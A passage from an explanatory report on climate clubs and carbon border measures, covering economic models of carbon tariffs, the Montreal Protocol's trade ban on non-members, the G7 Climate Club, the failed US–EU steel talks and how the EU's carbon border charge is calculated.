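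The EU can start a global club in this model even though it produces only about a quarter of world output, well below Hagen and Schneider's threshold. This is partly because countries trade more with some partners than with others. Turkey would rather have a trade war with distant outsiders than with the EU, whereas the identical countries in the earlier example care only about how many countries are on each side. The penalties are also much heavier than Hagen and Schneider's, and joining brings free trade with other members.

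But the model also assumes that the founders stay in the club. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check that the founders are better off than they are today, but not whether one of them would do even better by leaving. This matters most for the United States, because it appears to care much less about climate damage than the EU does. Using each government's environmental taxes, they estimate that it values avoiding that damage at $6.80 a ton in the United States and $53.20 in the EU. Now that the United States is outside the Paris Agreement, the row with the EU as sole founder is the closest to present conditions.

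The results were similar in five alternative versions, including one with a social cost of carbon of $92. The model leaves out innovation in renewable energy, which could make joining cheaper.

### Carbon tariffs as a threat

A carbon-based tariff can also work as a threat if members remove it for countries that limit their emissions. The border tax in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's comparison gives no credit for a carbon price in the exporting country, so it gives that country's government no reason to introduce one. *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs* (Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford, 2013) models a tariff that is removed when a country limits its emissions.

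The coalition in this model consists of the countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, except Russia. It has committed to cutting world emissions by about 10 percent and can put carbon tariffs on energy-intensive goods such as steel and chemicals. The six outsiders are China, India, Russia and three groups of smaller countries. Each can make the same percentage cut as the coalition, retaliate, or do nothing. An outsider retaliates by putting a tariff on the coalition's energy-intensive goods that raises as much revenue as the carbon tariff does.

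Of the six outsiders, China and Russia choose to limit their emissions, and the other four retaliate. The cost of reaching the target falls from 0.41 percent of global welfare to 0.19 percent, mostly because China has so many cheap ways to cut emissions. A 14 percent reduction requires a carbon price of $7 a ton in China and $27 in the coalition. If none of the outsiders responded, the carbon tariffs would lower the cost only to 0.39 percent, so nearly all of the tariffs' value comes from the threat of imposing them.

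China has another motive to limit its emissions, however. Böhringer and colleagues hold global emissions constant in their model, so every ton China cuts is a ton the coalition doesn't have to cut. The coalition's economies then do better and buy more Chinese goods. When Europe is the only coalition member, China limits its emissions even if Europe has no tariffs.

To reduce total emissions further, a coalition has to maintain its own cuts when others join. In the version of the model where it does this, the coalition cuts its emissions by 20 percent whether or not others join, and it can get outsiders to accept cuts of at most 10 percent. China, Russia and India agree to this, and the global reduction rises from about 9 percent to about 15 percent.

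The differences between the outsiders' options are small. Retaliating instead of cooperating would lower China's welfare by 0.06 percent and Russia's by 0.01 percent. If retaliating countries tax all of the coalition's goods and raise twice as much revenue as before, Russia retaliates too. China cooperates in every version, but a government that disliked giving in to foreign pressure might well accept a 0.06 percent loss to avoid doing so.

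The United States would be harder to threaten with carbon tariffs. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, Böhringer and Rutherford examined whether other countries could use such tariffs to bring it back. They concluded that the threat would not be credible if the United States could retaliate against all imports. A tariff war with both China and Europe might hurt the United States more than complying with the agreement would, but China would be better off letting the United States leave than fighting such a war.

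### Asking less of outsiders

A club that fears retaliation can make joining cheaper. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a club in which a few large economies form a first tier and set their own carbon prices. All other countries are in the second tier and must charge a fixed fraction, called the match rate, of the first tier's average price or face tariffs.

The arrangement also gives the first tier a reason to do more. When it raises its own price, prices abroad rise too, so it gets a larger climate benefit for what it spends at home. Iverson compares this to a donor who promises to match other people's gifts to charity. If countries differ only in size, and the first tier has a share φ of world damage, a match rate of α leads to

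*first-tier price ÷ social cost of carbon = φ + α × (1 − φ)*

For instance, a first tier that suffers a quarter of world damage would on its own choose a price 25 percent of the efficient one, and 55 percent with a match rate of 40 percent.

Even a low match rate saves a lot of money, because the first cuts in any country are the cheapest. The United States and the EU produce about 22 percent of global emissions. If they made all the cuts themselves, the total cost would be about 11 times as high as if the cuts were divided efficiently among countries. With a match rate of 10 percent, it would be 2.5 times as high.

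Iverson adapted Nordhaus's model to 11 large economies, used data for 2019, and tested every possible first tier. In the main result, the United States and the EU form the first tier, and the match rate is 42 percent. The first tier would charge 60 percent of the social cost of carbon, which Iverson puts at $120 a ton, so its price would be about $72 and the second tier's about $30. Global abatement reaches about a third of the efficient level, compared with 7 percent when countries act separately and 9 percent if the United States and the EU form an ordinary club that nobody else joins.

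The EU and Britain would also form a stable pair, as would the EU and Australia. The United States would prefer that the EU and Britain form the pair instead, which would make it $3.6 billion a year better off. Since the American–European pair is worth about $320 billion a year more to the world, Iverson argues that small payments could overcome this preference. China belongs in the second tier, where it gains almost $70 billion a year, rather than the first, where it would lose $10 billion.

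The United States and the EU also have to threaten each other with tariffs to reach these figures. If they are unwilling to, perhaps because each is too big to punish, abatement falls to 16 percent of the efficient level.

Iverson acknowledges that people may see the scheme as neocolonial bullying, with rich countries forcing poorer ones to help solve a problem that the rich largely caused. Iverson replies that some coercion is necessary, and that second-tier countries gain the most from it because they get the climate benefit at a lower carbon price.

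It is less clear that outsiders would accept the scheme. Iverson doesn't model the decision to retaliate, and instead assumes that the highest match rate outsiders will tolerate equals the first tier's share of world GDP. Iverson describes this rule as ad hoc. The 42 percent match rate is therefore just the combined American and European share of world GDP. If a much lower match rate would provoke retaliation, the scheme would accomplish much less.

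A club can also avoid retaliation by rewarding its members, since outsiders then face no new tariff to retaliate against. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?*, simulated a club whose members become more productive by sharing technology. In a simplified version, sharing and sanctions of equal strength support the same participation, but in the full simulations sharing sustains larger coalitions. Coalitions tend to shrink as the planet warms, because the gains from free-riding grow faster than the gains from cooperating, but enough sharing can prevent this. Zhu and colleagues calculate the minimum rate of sharing over time that would keep every region in the club. They assume that shared technology is free to provide, which makes sharing look somewhat better than it is, because a company or country that gives up a technological lead may lose a good deal.

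### What the models agree on, and why they differ

In all of these studies, a border tax does little for the climate unless it changes what foreign governments do, and a club's bargaining power comes mainly from the size of its market. As in Nordhaus's model, a higher carbon price cuts each member's emissions further but makes some countries unwilling to join. Bourany, who works out the best carbon price, tariff and membership together, finds the same tradeoff.

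The later models differ mostly on whether a small group can start a club, and much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the founders. Hagen and Schneider let any member leave at any time, so a small club that meets retaliation collapses. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour keep the founders in place while other countries decide whether to join, and the club grows to include the whole world. Real founders would presumably be somewhere in between. Governments can commit through legislation and treaties, but they can also withdraw, as some did from the Kyoto and Paris agreements.

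The models differ just as much in how they treat retaliation. In Hagen and Schneider's model, outsiders automatically retaliate at the same rate as the club's tariff. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's, they also retaliate automatically, but at the rate that benefits them most. In Iverson's, they never retaliate, because the first tier always stops just short of provoking them. Only Böhringer and colleagues let outsiders decide whether to retaliate, and in their model the decision varies by country.

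Even there, an outsider retaliates only if doing so raises its national welfare. Real governments must also consider exporters who would suffer in a trade war and voters who would resent giving in, and these pressures could easily outweigh gains and losses as small as those in the model.

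## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members

Economists' models give different predictions of how outsiders respond to a trade penalty. Supporters of penalties most often cite the Montreal Protocol, a real case in which every outsider eventually joined. Governments agreed on the treaty in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, a thin band of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Members phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone and refuse to trade in them with countries outside the treaty.

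### The chemicals and the cuts

The protocol's main target was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. CFCs are cheap and non-toxic, and they don't burn. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists presented evidence of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

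Under the 1987 agreement, members had to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They also had to freeze both for three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Members later tightened the schedule, so rich countries gave up CFCs almost entirely by the end of 1995 and developing countries had until 2010.

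The European Community wanted the protocol to limit only production. It exported about 40 percent of what it made, so it could have met its own needs by exporting less. The United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and the two sides settled on limiting both. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the trade article for the United States, gives this account in an oral history from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Barrett points out that a limit on consumption also reduces leakage while some countries are still outside the protocol, because a member can't close a CFC plant and import the same chemicals instead.

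### How Article 4 worked

Article 4 of the treaty deals with outsiders. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the original wording (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme). At first only developing-country members had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members. Members later extended this to everyone, and the rules for the main CFCs and halons became:

| Trade with non-members | Rule for members | Date |
|---|---|---|
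| Imports of the chemicals | Banned | From January 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals | Banned | From January 1993 |
| Imports of products that contain them | Banned for six categories, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and insulation boards | Within a year of May 1992 |
| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Considered, then dropped | 1993 |

The last row could have covered an enormous range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food, but a CFC used to clean a circuit board leaves no detectable trace. The treaty's technical panel concluded that looking for such traces would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified.

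The export ban was a serious threat to countries without CFC factories. They would lose their supply at once if they stayed outside the treaty, while members could phase the chemicals out over years. Exporting countries also had a reason to want their customers to join, because from 1993 a member could no longer subtract sales to non-members when it calculated its consumption.

A non-member could avoid the ban without joining the treaty. Under paragraph 8, the members can exempt any country that submits data showing that it meets the treaty's limits. Reinstein says the negotiators added this because world trade law forbids discrimination "among countries where the same conditions prevail." Colombia was the first country to use the exemption. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* then offered a provisional exemption to any non-member that reported its compliance by March 31, 1993, and *Decision V/3* extended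 it for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey.

Poland was already a member of the original treaty by then, but it needed an exemption because, under the current version of UNEP's *Article 4*, a country that hasn't accepted the controls on a chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. Belgium and Portugal later needed exemptions too, according to UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*. The penalty therefore depended on what a country did about the chemicals, whether or not it had signed.

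### How membership grew

Sources differ on the number of original members. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* mentions 24 countries in 1987, while Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, say 46 nations originally adopted the treaty. The larger number probably includes countries that signed over the following year. The treaty took effect on January 1, 1989.

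Mexico joined in March 1988 and Nigeria that October, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. But very few other developing countries joined before the members met in London in June 1990. Membership then grew quickly, reaching 163 by September 1997. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people, and most were newly formed or at war. San Marino joined in 2009, and South Sudan joined in 2012, soon after its independence. The treaty now has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union). It and its parent convention were the first UN treaties that every country ratified.

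South Korea is the best-documented case of a country joining at least partly because of the trade ban. American officials had tried and failed to get Korea to attend the 1987 talks. Reinstein says Article 4 was meant to show countries like Korea that they would not gain commercially by staying out. He gives the example of small refrigerators. The replacement chemicals cost more and worked slightly less well at the time, so a Korean company that kept using CFCs could have undersold its American competitors.

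Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed. Its factories supplied 36 percent of domestic consumption in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990. It also expected switching away from CFCs to cost much more than the financial help on offer. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 put its access to the American and European markets in doubt. Korea joined on February 27, 1992, about three months before the list of banned products took effect and ten months before the export ban.

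Members turned out to be unable to carry out the threat that had probably worried Korea most, a ban on electronics made with CFCs but not containing them. They dropped the idea in 1993, more than a year after Korea had joined.

The OECD also lists other reasons for Korea to join, including public concern about the ozone layer, technical help, and signals from multinational companies that they would stop using CFCs anyway. A later OECD case study of Korea supports the last reason, reporting that CFCs had made a product unsalable in most export markets. Korea cut its use of the main controlled chemicals by 69 percent between 1992 and 2001, although as a developing country it could have waited. By then its customers' own rules and preferences, as well as the treaty, gave it reason to make cuts.

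Some countries could join the protocol without immediately cutting their use of the chemicals it controls. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main controlled chemicals nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India. This was legal because the treaty gives developing countries ten extra years to make cuts. Russia, which did not qualify for the extra time, missed its targets in 1996, and the other members responded mainly by recommending financial help. In 1997, members rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up the required import and export licenses. In practice, outsiders faced harsher treatment than members that broke the rules. Barrett warns that if a climate treaty worked this way, countries could join to escape the penalty and then not comply.

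### The tipping point

Barrett considers the trade ban the main reason countries joined and complied. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he argues that each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, and that once enough countries had joined, the rest had little choice but to join too. The OECD calls this mechanism an "accelerator."

Suppose replacing CFCs would cost a country $60 million a year, and the trade ban costs an outsider $1 million a year for each member that refuses to trade with it. These numbers are invented and leave out the country's own benefit from a healthier ozone layer. With 30 members, the ban costs the country only $30 million a year, so it stays out. The tipping point is 60 members, above which the ban costs more than replacing CFCs and the country joins. If every outsider faces the same costs, the treaty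 either stays small or grows to include every country.

Economists call this a coordination game, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. This is better than free-riding, where a country gains by staying out whatever the others do, but countries can still get stuck below the tipping point.

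The threat also has to be believable. Nordhaus's tariff is believable because it makes members richer. Barrett argues that the ozone ban was believable because it prevented leakage. A member that had made its own manufacturers give up CFCs would not want foreign competitors to take their customers with cheaper CFC products, so it would want to enforce the ban even if the ban persuaded no other country to join.

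The import ban had been mandatory since 1990, and in 1993 members asked the treaty's secretariat, in Decision V/3, to tell non-members that the restrictions applied to all of them. Barrett's claim that members never imposed the restrictions, which matches Reinstein's recollection, is therefore slightly too strong. By 1993, however, the main producers had joined, so the ban had few important targets left when its harshest parts took effect.

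### Other reasons the treaty grew

Even so, countries had other reasons to join, and the richest ones hardly needed a penalty. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, notes that the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential states would have gained even by acting alone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. One research team estimated that skin cancer would quadruple by 2100 without controls, whereas under the tightened treaty the increase would peak at about 10 percent. A government could reasonably choose to act after weighing only its own citizens' health against the price of new refrigerants.

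This is very different from Nordhaus's example, in which the United States loses by joining a climate club that has no tariffs. The ozone treaty's founders needed no threat to join, so the ban only had to bring in the countries that came later.

Substitutes also turned out to be cheap, although American industries had insisted that no affordable ones existed. The country had more than $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on CFCs, but in October 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that it could have alternatives on the market within about five years if it had the right incentives. Barrett notes that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. Hydrocarbon propellants, which replaced CFCs in spray cans, save American consumers an estimated $165 million a year.

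Cheap substitutes help explain why members could tighten the schedule so fast. They explain less well why countries joined, because governments had to decide before they knew how cheap the substitutes would be. Korea, for example, expected high costs. The substitutes were also partly a result of the treaty. Reinstein says the 1987 cuts gave companies the signal to develop them.

The strongest rival explanation is financial aid. India and China, which together had nearly 40 percent of the world's people, made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. At the London meeting in 1990, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. The Fund began with $160 million for 1991–93, and members added $80 million to cover India and China. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

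These are small sums compared with the cost of climate policy. In Nordhaus's example, a carbon price of $25 costs the United States $11.9 billion a year. The extra $80 million for India and China, spread over three years, is well under 1 percent of that.

The Fund and the ban probably depended on each other. In the invented example, suppose a fund pays $40 million of each country's $60 million cost of replacing CFCs. The tipping point falls from 60 members to 20, so a treaty with 30 members can grow to include everyone. Without the trade ban, each country would still be $20 million worse off for joining and would refuse. The OECD similarly concludes that the Fund brought in India and China, and that the trade restrictions then made joining the better choice for practically everyone else.

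### Could the ban have worked without payments?

From 1987 to 1990, the treaty included the trade ban and the ten-year delay for developing countries but no fund, and very few developing countries joined. This is the closest thing to a test of whether the ban alone could have persuaded them to join, and it suggests that it could not. But the test wasn't a fair one, because the import ban began only in 1990 and the export ban was still years away, so governments could wait and see.

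The timing of later decisions to join doesn't settle the matter either. Pakistan and Paraguay joined in December 1992, just before the export ban began. But members formally established the Fund that same month, replacing a temporary version, so either the ban or the Fund could have been the reason they joined.

Trade may also have influenced later decisions to ratify amendments to the protocol. Countries had to ratify each set of amendments separately, and Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that those that liberalized trade tended to do so sooner. This is evidence more about the appeal of better trade terms than about the ban, and countries that open up to trade may also ratify treaties sooner for other reasons.

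The ban would be difficult to copy for climate change. An inspector can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but a steel beam does not contain the carbon dioxide emitted in another country when it was made. A trade measure against carbon leakage therefore has to depend on how producers made the goods, and ozone negotiators gave up on that kind of restriction in 1993. Barrett doubts that broad trade restrictions would work as well for climate. In January 2024, he and several colleagues called instead for narrower, binding climate agreements that follow the Montreal model, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*.

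Mavroidis and Tarr are more optimistic about a broad club. Their 2026 proposal combines high tariffs on outsiders' carbon-intensive goods, a surcharge of up to 10 percent on most of their other exports, and a multilateral fund that only members can draw on. They expect the cost of staying out to rise as countries join, as it did under the ozone treaty. But they concede that success may depend on the United States joining or at least not taking countermeasures.

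## The G7 Climate Club and the US–EU steel talks

In 2022 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, set up the Climate Club. It has no tariffs and no common carbon price. Around the same time, the United States and the European Union negotiated, but never concluded, a steel and aluminum agreement that would have penalized outsiders.

### From carbon pricing to a forum

Olaf Scholz suggested a climate club while he was Germany's finance minister, according to Table.Media's *Climate club starts work on decarbonization of industry* (2024). The EU's planned charge on carbon-intensive imports worried German exporters, and the club's German backers first promoted it as an alternative, according to Argus Media's *Climate Club initiative launches 'voluntary principles'* (2025).

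By 2022 Scholz was chancellor and Germany chaired the G7. At the June summit, G7 leaders agreed to establish the club by the end of the year, but carbon pricing was no longer at its center. Domien Vangenechten of the think tank E3G told Mining Technology that the idea of building global cooperation around carbon pricing had "lost steam" and that the focus had moved to heavy industry.

The leaders endorsed the G7's *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022) that December. The club has three areas of work:

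- Members compare their climate policies, whether or not these involve a carbon price, and discuss carbon leakage and how to measure industrial emissions.
- They try to agree on what counts as near-zero-emission steel or cement, and to create markets for such materials.
- They help developing countries find money and technical advice for cleaner industry, on a voluntary basis.

A country that joins the club commits to carrying out the Paris Agreement, reaching net zero emissions around mid-century and cleaning up its industry faster. The terms set no minimum carbon price and no penalty for members or outsiders. They do allow a smaller group of members to go further without the rest, which could in principle include adopting stricter rules within the club.

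The OECD and the International Energy Agency (IEA) host the club's secretariat. According to the IEA, 36 members launched the club at the COP28 climate conference on December 1, 2023. Lockwood and Pastor (2024), in *Accelerating industrial decarbonisation*, count them as 35 countries and the EU. Mexico became the 47th member in November 2025. Other members include Japan, South Korea, Canada, Egypt and Bangladesh. As of September 2025, China, the United States, India, Brazil and Russia were not members, although the United States had endorsed the club's terms in 2022 as a member of the G7.

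### Why it has no penalty

The United States had no national carbon price and no plans for one, so a club with a minimum price would have excluded the G7's largest economy. Mining Technology reported that the G7 promised in its June 2022 statement to look for a way to compare carbon prices with "other carbon mitigation approaches," a promise that seemed designed for the Americans. Washington was also lobbying European lawmakers to slow the EU's import charge.

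Germany also wanted developing countries in the club. "This is not an exclusive club," Scholz said when it was set up, according to Daily Times' *G-7 establishes Climate Club to tackle global warming*. Germany later recruited governments in the Global South to make the club more representative, and the threat of tariffs would presumably have made that harder.

Governments also wanted to avoid a trade conflict. The club's terms require its work on carbon leakage to comply with international rules, whereas Nordhaus's flat tariff would require changing them. Some observers suspected in 2022 that the club's real purpose was to prevent objections to the EU's charge.

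Each of these concerns led the founders to ask less of members so that more countries would join. Barrett describes the same tradeoff in climate treaties generally.

### What the club has produced

In September 2025 the club published voluntary principles on carbon leakage, which the United Kingdom and Türkiye had drafted. They call for transparent emissions reporting and recognize each government's right to choose its own climate policies. At COP30 in November, members pledged to increase the market share of low-emission steel and cement. Germany's environment minister, Carsten Schneider, said in the text of his speech, *Keynote on the Climate Club* (2025), that members were working toward "potentially setting a quantitative target" by the next conference.

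The club also runs a matchmaking service that connects developing countries with funders and technical experts. By Schneider's count, it supported nine countries in a year and identified 20 project matches. Separately, Germany, the United Kingdom and the World Bank-backed Climate Investment Funds pledged $1.3 billion in 2024 for cleaner industry in developing countries.

The club was still active in late 2026. Türkiye had replaced Chile as co-chair alongside Germany, according to *Türkiye and Germany to Co-Chair the Climate Club* (2025), from the Turkish Directorate of Climate Change. At COP31 in Antalya that November, the club welcomed an OECD guide to industrial transformation, according to Yeşil Haber's *İklim Kulübü sanayi dönüşümü kılavuzunu COP31’de destekledi* (2026). It isn't clear whether members ever set the steel and cement target. COP31 ended without a joint declaration, and the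 G7 had left the term "climate change" off its agenda that June, as Carbon Pulse's *G7 could still address fossil fuel reliance* (2026) reported.

### Does a forum change anything?

The best case for the club is its work on measurement. Countries have no binding common definition of low-carbon steel and no agreed way to measure the carbon emitted in making a ton of it. Low-carbon steel is expected to cost 10 to 50 percent more than ordinary steel and is no better as a material, so producers need buyers who will pay extra for lower emissions, and those buyers need to know that the emissions are lower. Agreements on measurement can also hold without penalties, because a shared method becomes more useful to each country as others adopt it, as with the 1912 accord on measuring time. Any future carbon tariff would depend on such a method.

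The club's co-chairs add that it can build trust between rich and emerging countries in climate negotiations, according to Table.Media's *Climate club* (2024).

Measuring emissions gives no one a financial reason to cut them. In Nordhaus's example, the United States would lose by joining a club with a carbon price but no tariff on outsiders. The G7's club avoids that problem by not requiring a carbon price. A steelmaker in a member country therefore faces the same costs and foreign competitors as before, unless its government changes domestic rules.

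The club doesn't offer much exclusive benefit either. Brazil was not a member in November 2025, yet it endorsed the club's roadmap on helping developing countries clean up their industry. Brazil was also among the first seven countries in line for support from the Climate Investment Funds, according to Argus Media's *Cop* (2025). Supporting Brazil is probably good for the climate, since it makes a lot of steel, but it gives Brazil little reason to join.

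Other climate clubs have a similar record. *Climate club politics*, Unger's 2026 review of 136 publications, finds that no existing club imposes tariffs or other strong penalties. Most of the literature is about hypothetical clubs. Existing clubs mainly share knowledge, train officials, help governments write policy and draw attention to neglected subjects. Many resemble what researchers call "discussion clubs."

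Unger reviews research that gives several reasons to doubt that these clubs cut emissions by much. A study of 93 climate alliances found that few had concrete or numerical goals. Some clubs also attract countries that already meet the club's requirements. Most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, for example, either had no coal in their energy mix when they joined or had nearly phased it out. A club can therefore gain many members without changing much about what they do.

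Under the Global Methane Pledge, about 160 countries agreed to a collective target of cutting methane emissions by 30 percent by 2030. Four years after the pledge began, only a few had concrete plans, and even fewer could show verified cuts.

Unger cautions that researchers rarely have the data to say how much of any reduction in emissions is due to a club. Training and technical advice might also reduce emissions later on. Nobody has built the kind of club that economists recommend, so the disappointing record of existing clubs is weak evidence against it.

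### A steel deal with tariffs on outsiders

The US–EU steel talks came much closer to Nordhaus's idea, although they began as a way to end a trade dispute. In 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25 percent on imported steel and 10 percent on aluminum, using Section 232, an American law on imports that threaten national security. The EU retaliated with tariffs on American goods and brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In October 2021 the Biden administration let in a quota of European metal tariff-free. The White House's *Joint US-EU Statement on Trade in Steel and Aluminum* (2021) announced that the two sides would negotiate a "global arrangement to address carbon intensity and global overcapacity." This became the Global Arrangement on Sustainable Steel and Aluminum.

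The United States and the EU appeared to have strong incentives to reach a deal. They were the world's two largest steel importers, so access to their combined market was valuable to outsiders. Both also wanted to avoid another round of tariffs. The 2018 tariffs had affected about €6.4 billion of European steel exports. *Between hope and failure* (Unger and Quitzow, 2026) examines why the deal still failed, using documents and 27 interviews, informal talks and related events.

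| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon rule | One limit for all steel, however producers make it | Separate treatment of steel from scrap and steel from ore |
| Penalty | Tariff on metal above the limit, lower for members | Link to the EU's own import charge, ideally with an American carbon price |
| Section 232 | Keep it as the legal basis | Abolish it or exempt Europe permanently |
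| China | Exclude it | Avoid a direct confrontation |

### Why the talks failed

The United States and the EU disagreed over the carbon rule because they make steel differently. About 68 percent of American steel comes from electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap. About 61 percent of European steel comes from blast furnaces, which use coal to turn ore into iron and emit roughly three times as much carbon dioxide per ton of steel as arc furnaces.

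Suppose, using invented numbers, that an arc furnace emits 0.6 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, a blast furnace emits 1.8, and the limit is 1.2. The arc furnace already meets the limit. The blast furnace must cut its emissions by a third to avoid the tariff. If steel made from ore had its own limit of 1.9, the blast furnace would meet it too, even though it emits three times as much per ton as the arc furnace.

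Both sides had reasonable arguments. A single limit treats a ton of carbon dioxide the same wherever it comes from. But scrap supplied only about 30 percent of the metal used in steelmaking in 2021, so the world can't make all its steel from scrap, and most of the emissions cuts have to come from blast furnaces.

The American proposal would have set the limit at the highest carbon intensity in the American industry. American plants would have met it from the start, while dirtier producers abroad would have paid a penalty. That penalty resembled the one in Nordhaus's climate club, but the proposal required very little of its members, and critics doubted that it would lead American steelmakers to cut emissions at all.

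The EU worried that a separate metals tariff would undermine the import charge it was preparing on the same timetable. It also wanted an arrangement that complied with WTO rules, which the Biden administration was more willing to work around. Keeping Section 232 would probably also have let the administration avoid a vote in Congress.

The two sides also wanted different things from China. One of the main US aims in the talks was to confront Chinese overproduction. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, which is meant to get countries to join, a tariff meant to keep China out gives its government no reason to accept the club's rules. China makes more than half the world's steel, so its absence would have greatly limited the climate benefit.

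Biden's officials were also wary of upsetting steelworkers in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania before the 2024 election, while manufacturers that buy steel wanted low prices. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's view of climate politics.

Negotiators missed their October 2023 deadline. A month later, the European steelmakers' association EUROFER said in *Global Arrangement* (2023) that the two sides were still far apart. The governments then extended the tariff truce to the end of 2025, but Trump returned to office in January 2025, ended the negotiations and raised the metals tariffs to 50 percent.

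Unger and Quitzow suggest the difference in steelmaking may have been the biggest obstacle, though they say interviews of this kind can't really establish which factor mattered most. The talks had been stuck for more than a year when Trump's return ended them. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model assumes the founders are committed, but the EU and the United States couldn't agree on terms even for steel and aluminum.

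The talks did lead the US Trade Representative to commission a large assessment of the American steel industry's emissions, which a later agreement could use.

If the talks had succeeded, the American and European definition of clean steel could have become the global standard because the two markets are so large. That would have been a problem for poorer exporters, which had no part in writing the definition.

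### Metals agreements since then

The main metals measures of 2026 targeted overcapacity. In July the EU nearly halved the amount of steel it lets in duty-free, to about 18.35 million tons a year, and doubled the duty on imports above that limit to 50 percent, according to SMM's *Twin Barriers Force a Trade Reset* (2026). The quotas depend on the type of steel and its country of origin, so a foreign mill doesn't get a larger share by cutting its emissions.

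That autumn, a forum of 28 countries agreed on a "Milwaukee Framework" for coordinated action against steel subsidies and supply chains that hide where metal comes from (Silva, 2026, *Nations collaborate in OECD Framework to tackle worsening global steel overcapacity*). The framework addresses the American complaint about excess capacity, but its announced aims don't include a carbon-based tariff.

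The EU and the United Kingdom came closer to combining trade and climate policy. At a summit on November 20, 2026, they agreed to cooperate more closely on steel and to link their emissions trading systems (Silva, 2026, *EU and UK agree to strengthen steel trade cooperation*). But both already had a carbon price, so neither had to persuade the other to adopt one. The EU now applies its carbon charge, on top of the quotas, to steel from most other countries, even though no club has been formed.

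## The EU carbon border adjustment mechanism: how it works, and disputes over law and fairness

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is the first large carbon border charge. Since January 2026, companies that bring steel, cement and a few other goods into the EU have owed money for the emissions released in making them. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes it as a tool to "prevent carbon leakage and promote global decarbonisation." The EU can try to prevent leakage by itself, but global decarbonisation depends on what foreign companies and governments do.

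### How the charge works

The EU created the mechanism in 2023, in Regulation 2023/956. It covers iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen.

European factories that make these goods already face a carbon price under the EU Emissions Trading System. A factory must hand in one permit for each ton of carbon dioxide it emits. The EU limits the number of permits, and companies buy and sell them, which sets the price. Importers buy CBAM certificates instead, one for each ton of embedded emissions. The certificate price follows the average price at the EU's permit auctions, calculated quarterly for goods imported in 2026 and weekly from 2027. Importers can't trade certificates with each other, and the EU doesn't limit how many it sells.

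The embedded emissions of a ton of steel include emissions from the mill and from other plants that made its iron and other covered inputs. For cement and fertilizers, emissions from generating the electricity used to make them also count. An independent verifier has to check the figures.

An importer without verified emissions figures must use a default value, which depends on the product and the country it comes from. Johari explains in *Carbon Borders Without Differentiation* that the EU adds a mark-up of 10 percent to the default in 2026, rising to 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. Without a mark-up, every mill that emits more than its country's default would be better off not measuring its emissions. The mark-up reduces the number of mills in that position.

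To protect heavy industry from foreign competition, the EU has long given it many of its emissions permits for free. The number depends on a benchmark based on the emissions of the most efficient 10 percent of European plants. If importers had to pay for all of their emissions while European plants paid for only some, European plants would get double protection. The EU is therefore phasing out free permits and phasing in the import charge at the same rate. Under the 2023 schedule, European plants lose 2.5 percent of their free permits in 2026, 48.5 percent by 2030 and all of them by 2034. Until then, importers can deduct the emissions that free permits would have covered.

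A 2025 amendment exempts companies that import less than 50 tons of covered goods a year, but the exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. The European Commission estimated that this would free about 90 percent of importers from the charge while still covering about 99 percent of the emissions.

Article 9 of the regulation lets an importer deduct the carbon price that the producer paid in its own country, minus any rebate. Goods from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland are exempt because those countries take part in the EU's permit market or have linked their own to it.

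### The charge on one ton of steel

The charge can be written as

*charge = (embedded emissions − free-permit deduction) × certificate price − carbon price paid abroad*

Suppose a steel mill outside the EU emits 2.5 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, which Johari gives as the Indian average. Suppose also that the certificate price is €85, within the €83 to €92 that Johari cites as the projection for 2026, and that the benchmark is 1.6 tons, a round number close to what Johari's figures imply. European mills still receive 97.5 percent of their free permits in 2026, so the importer can deduct 97.5 percent of that benchmark, or 1.56 tons, and pays for the other 0.94.

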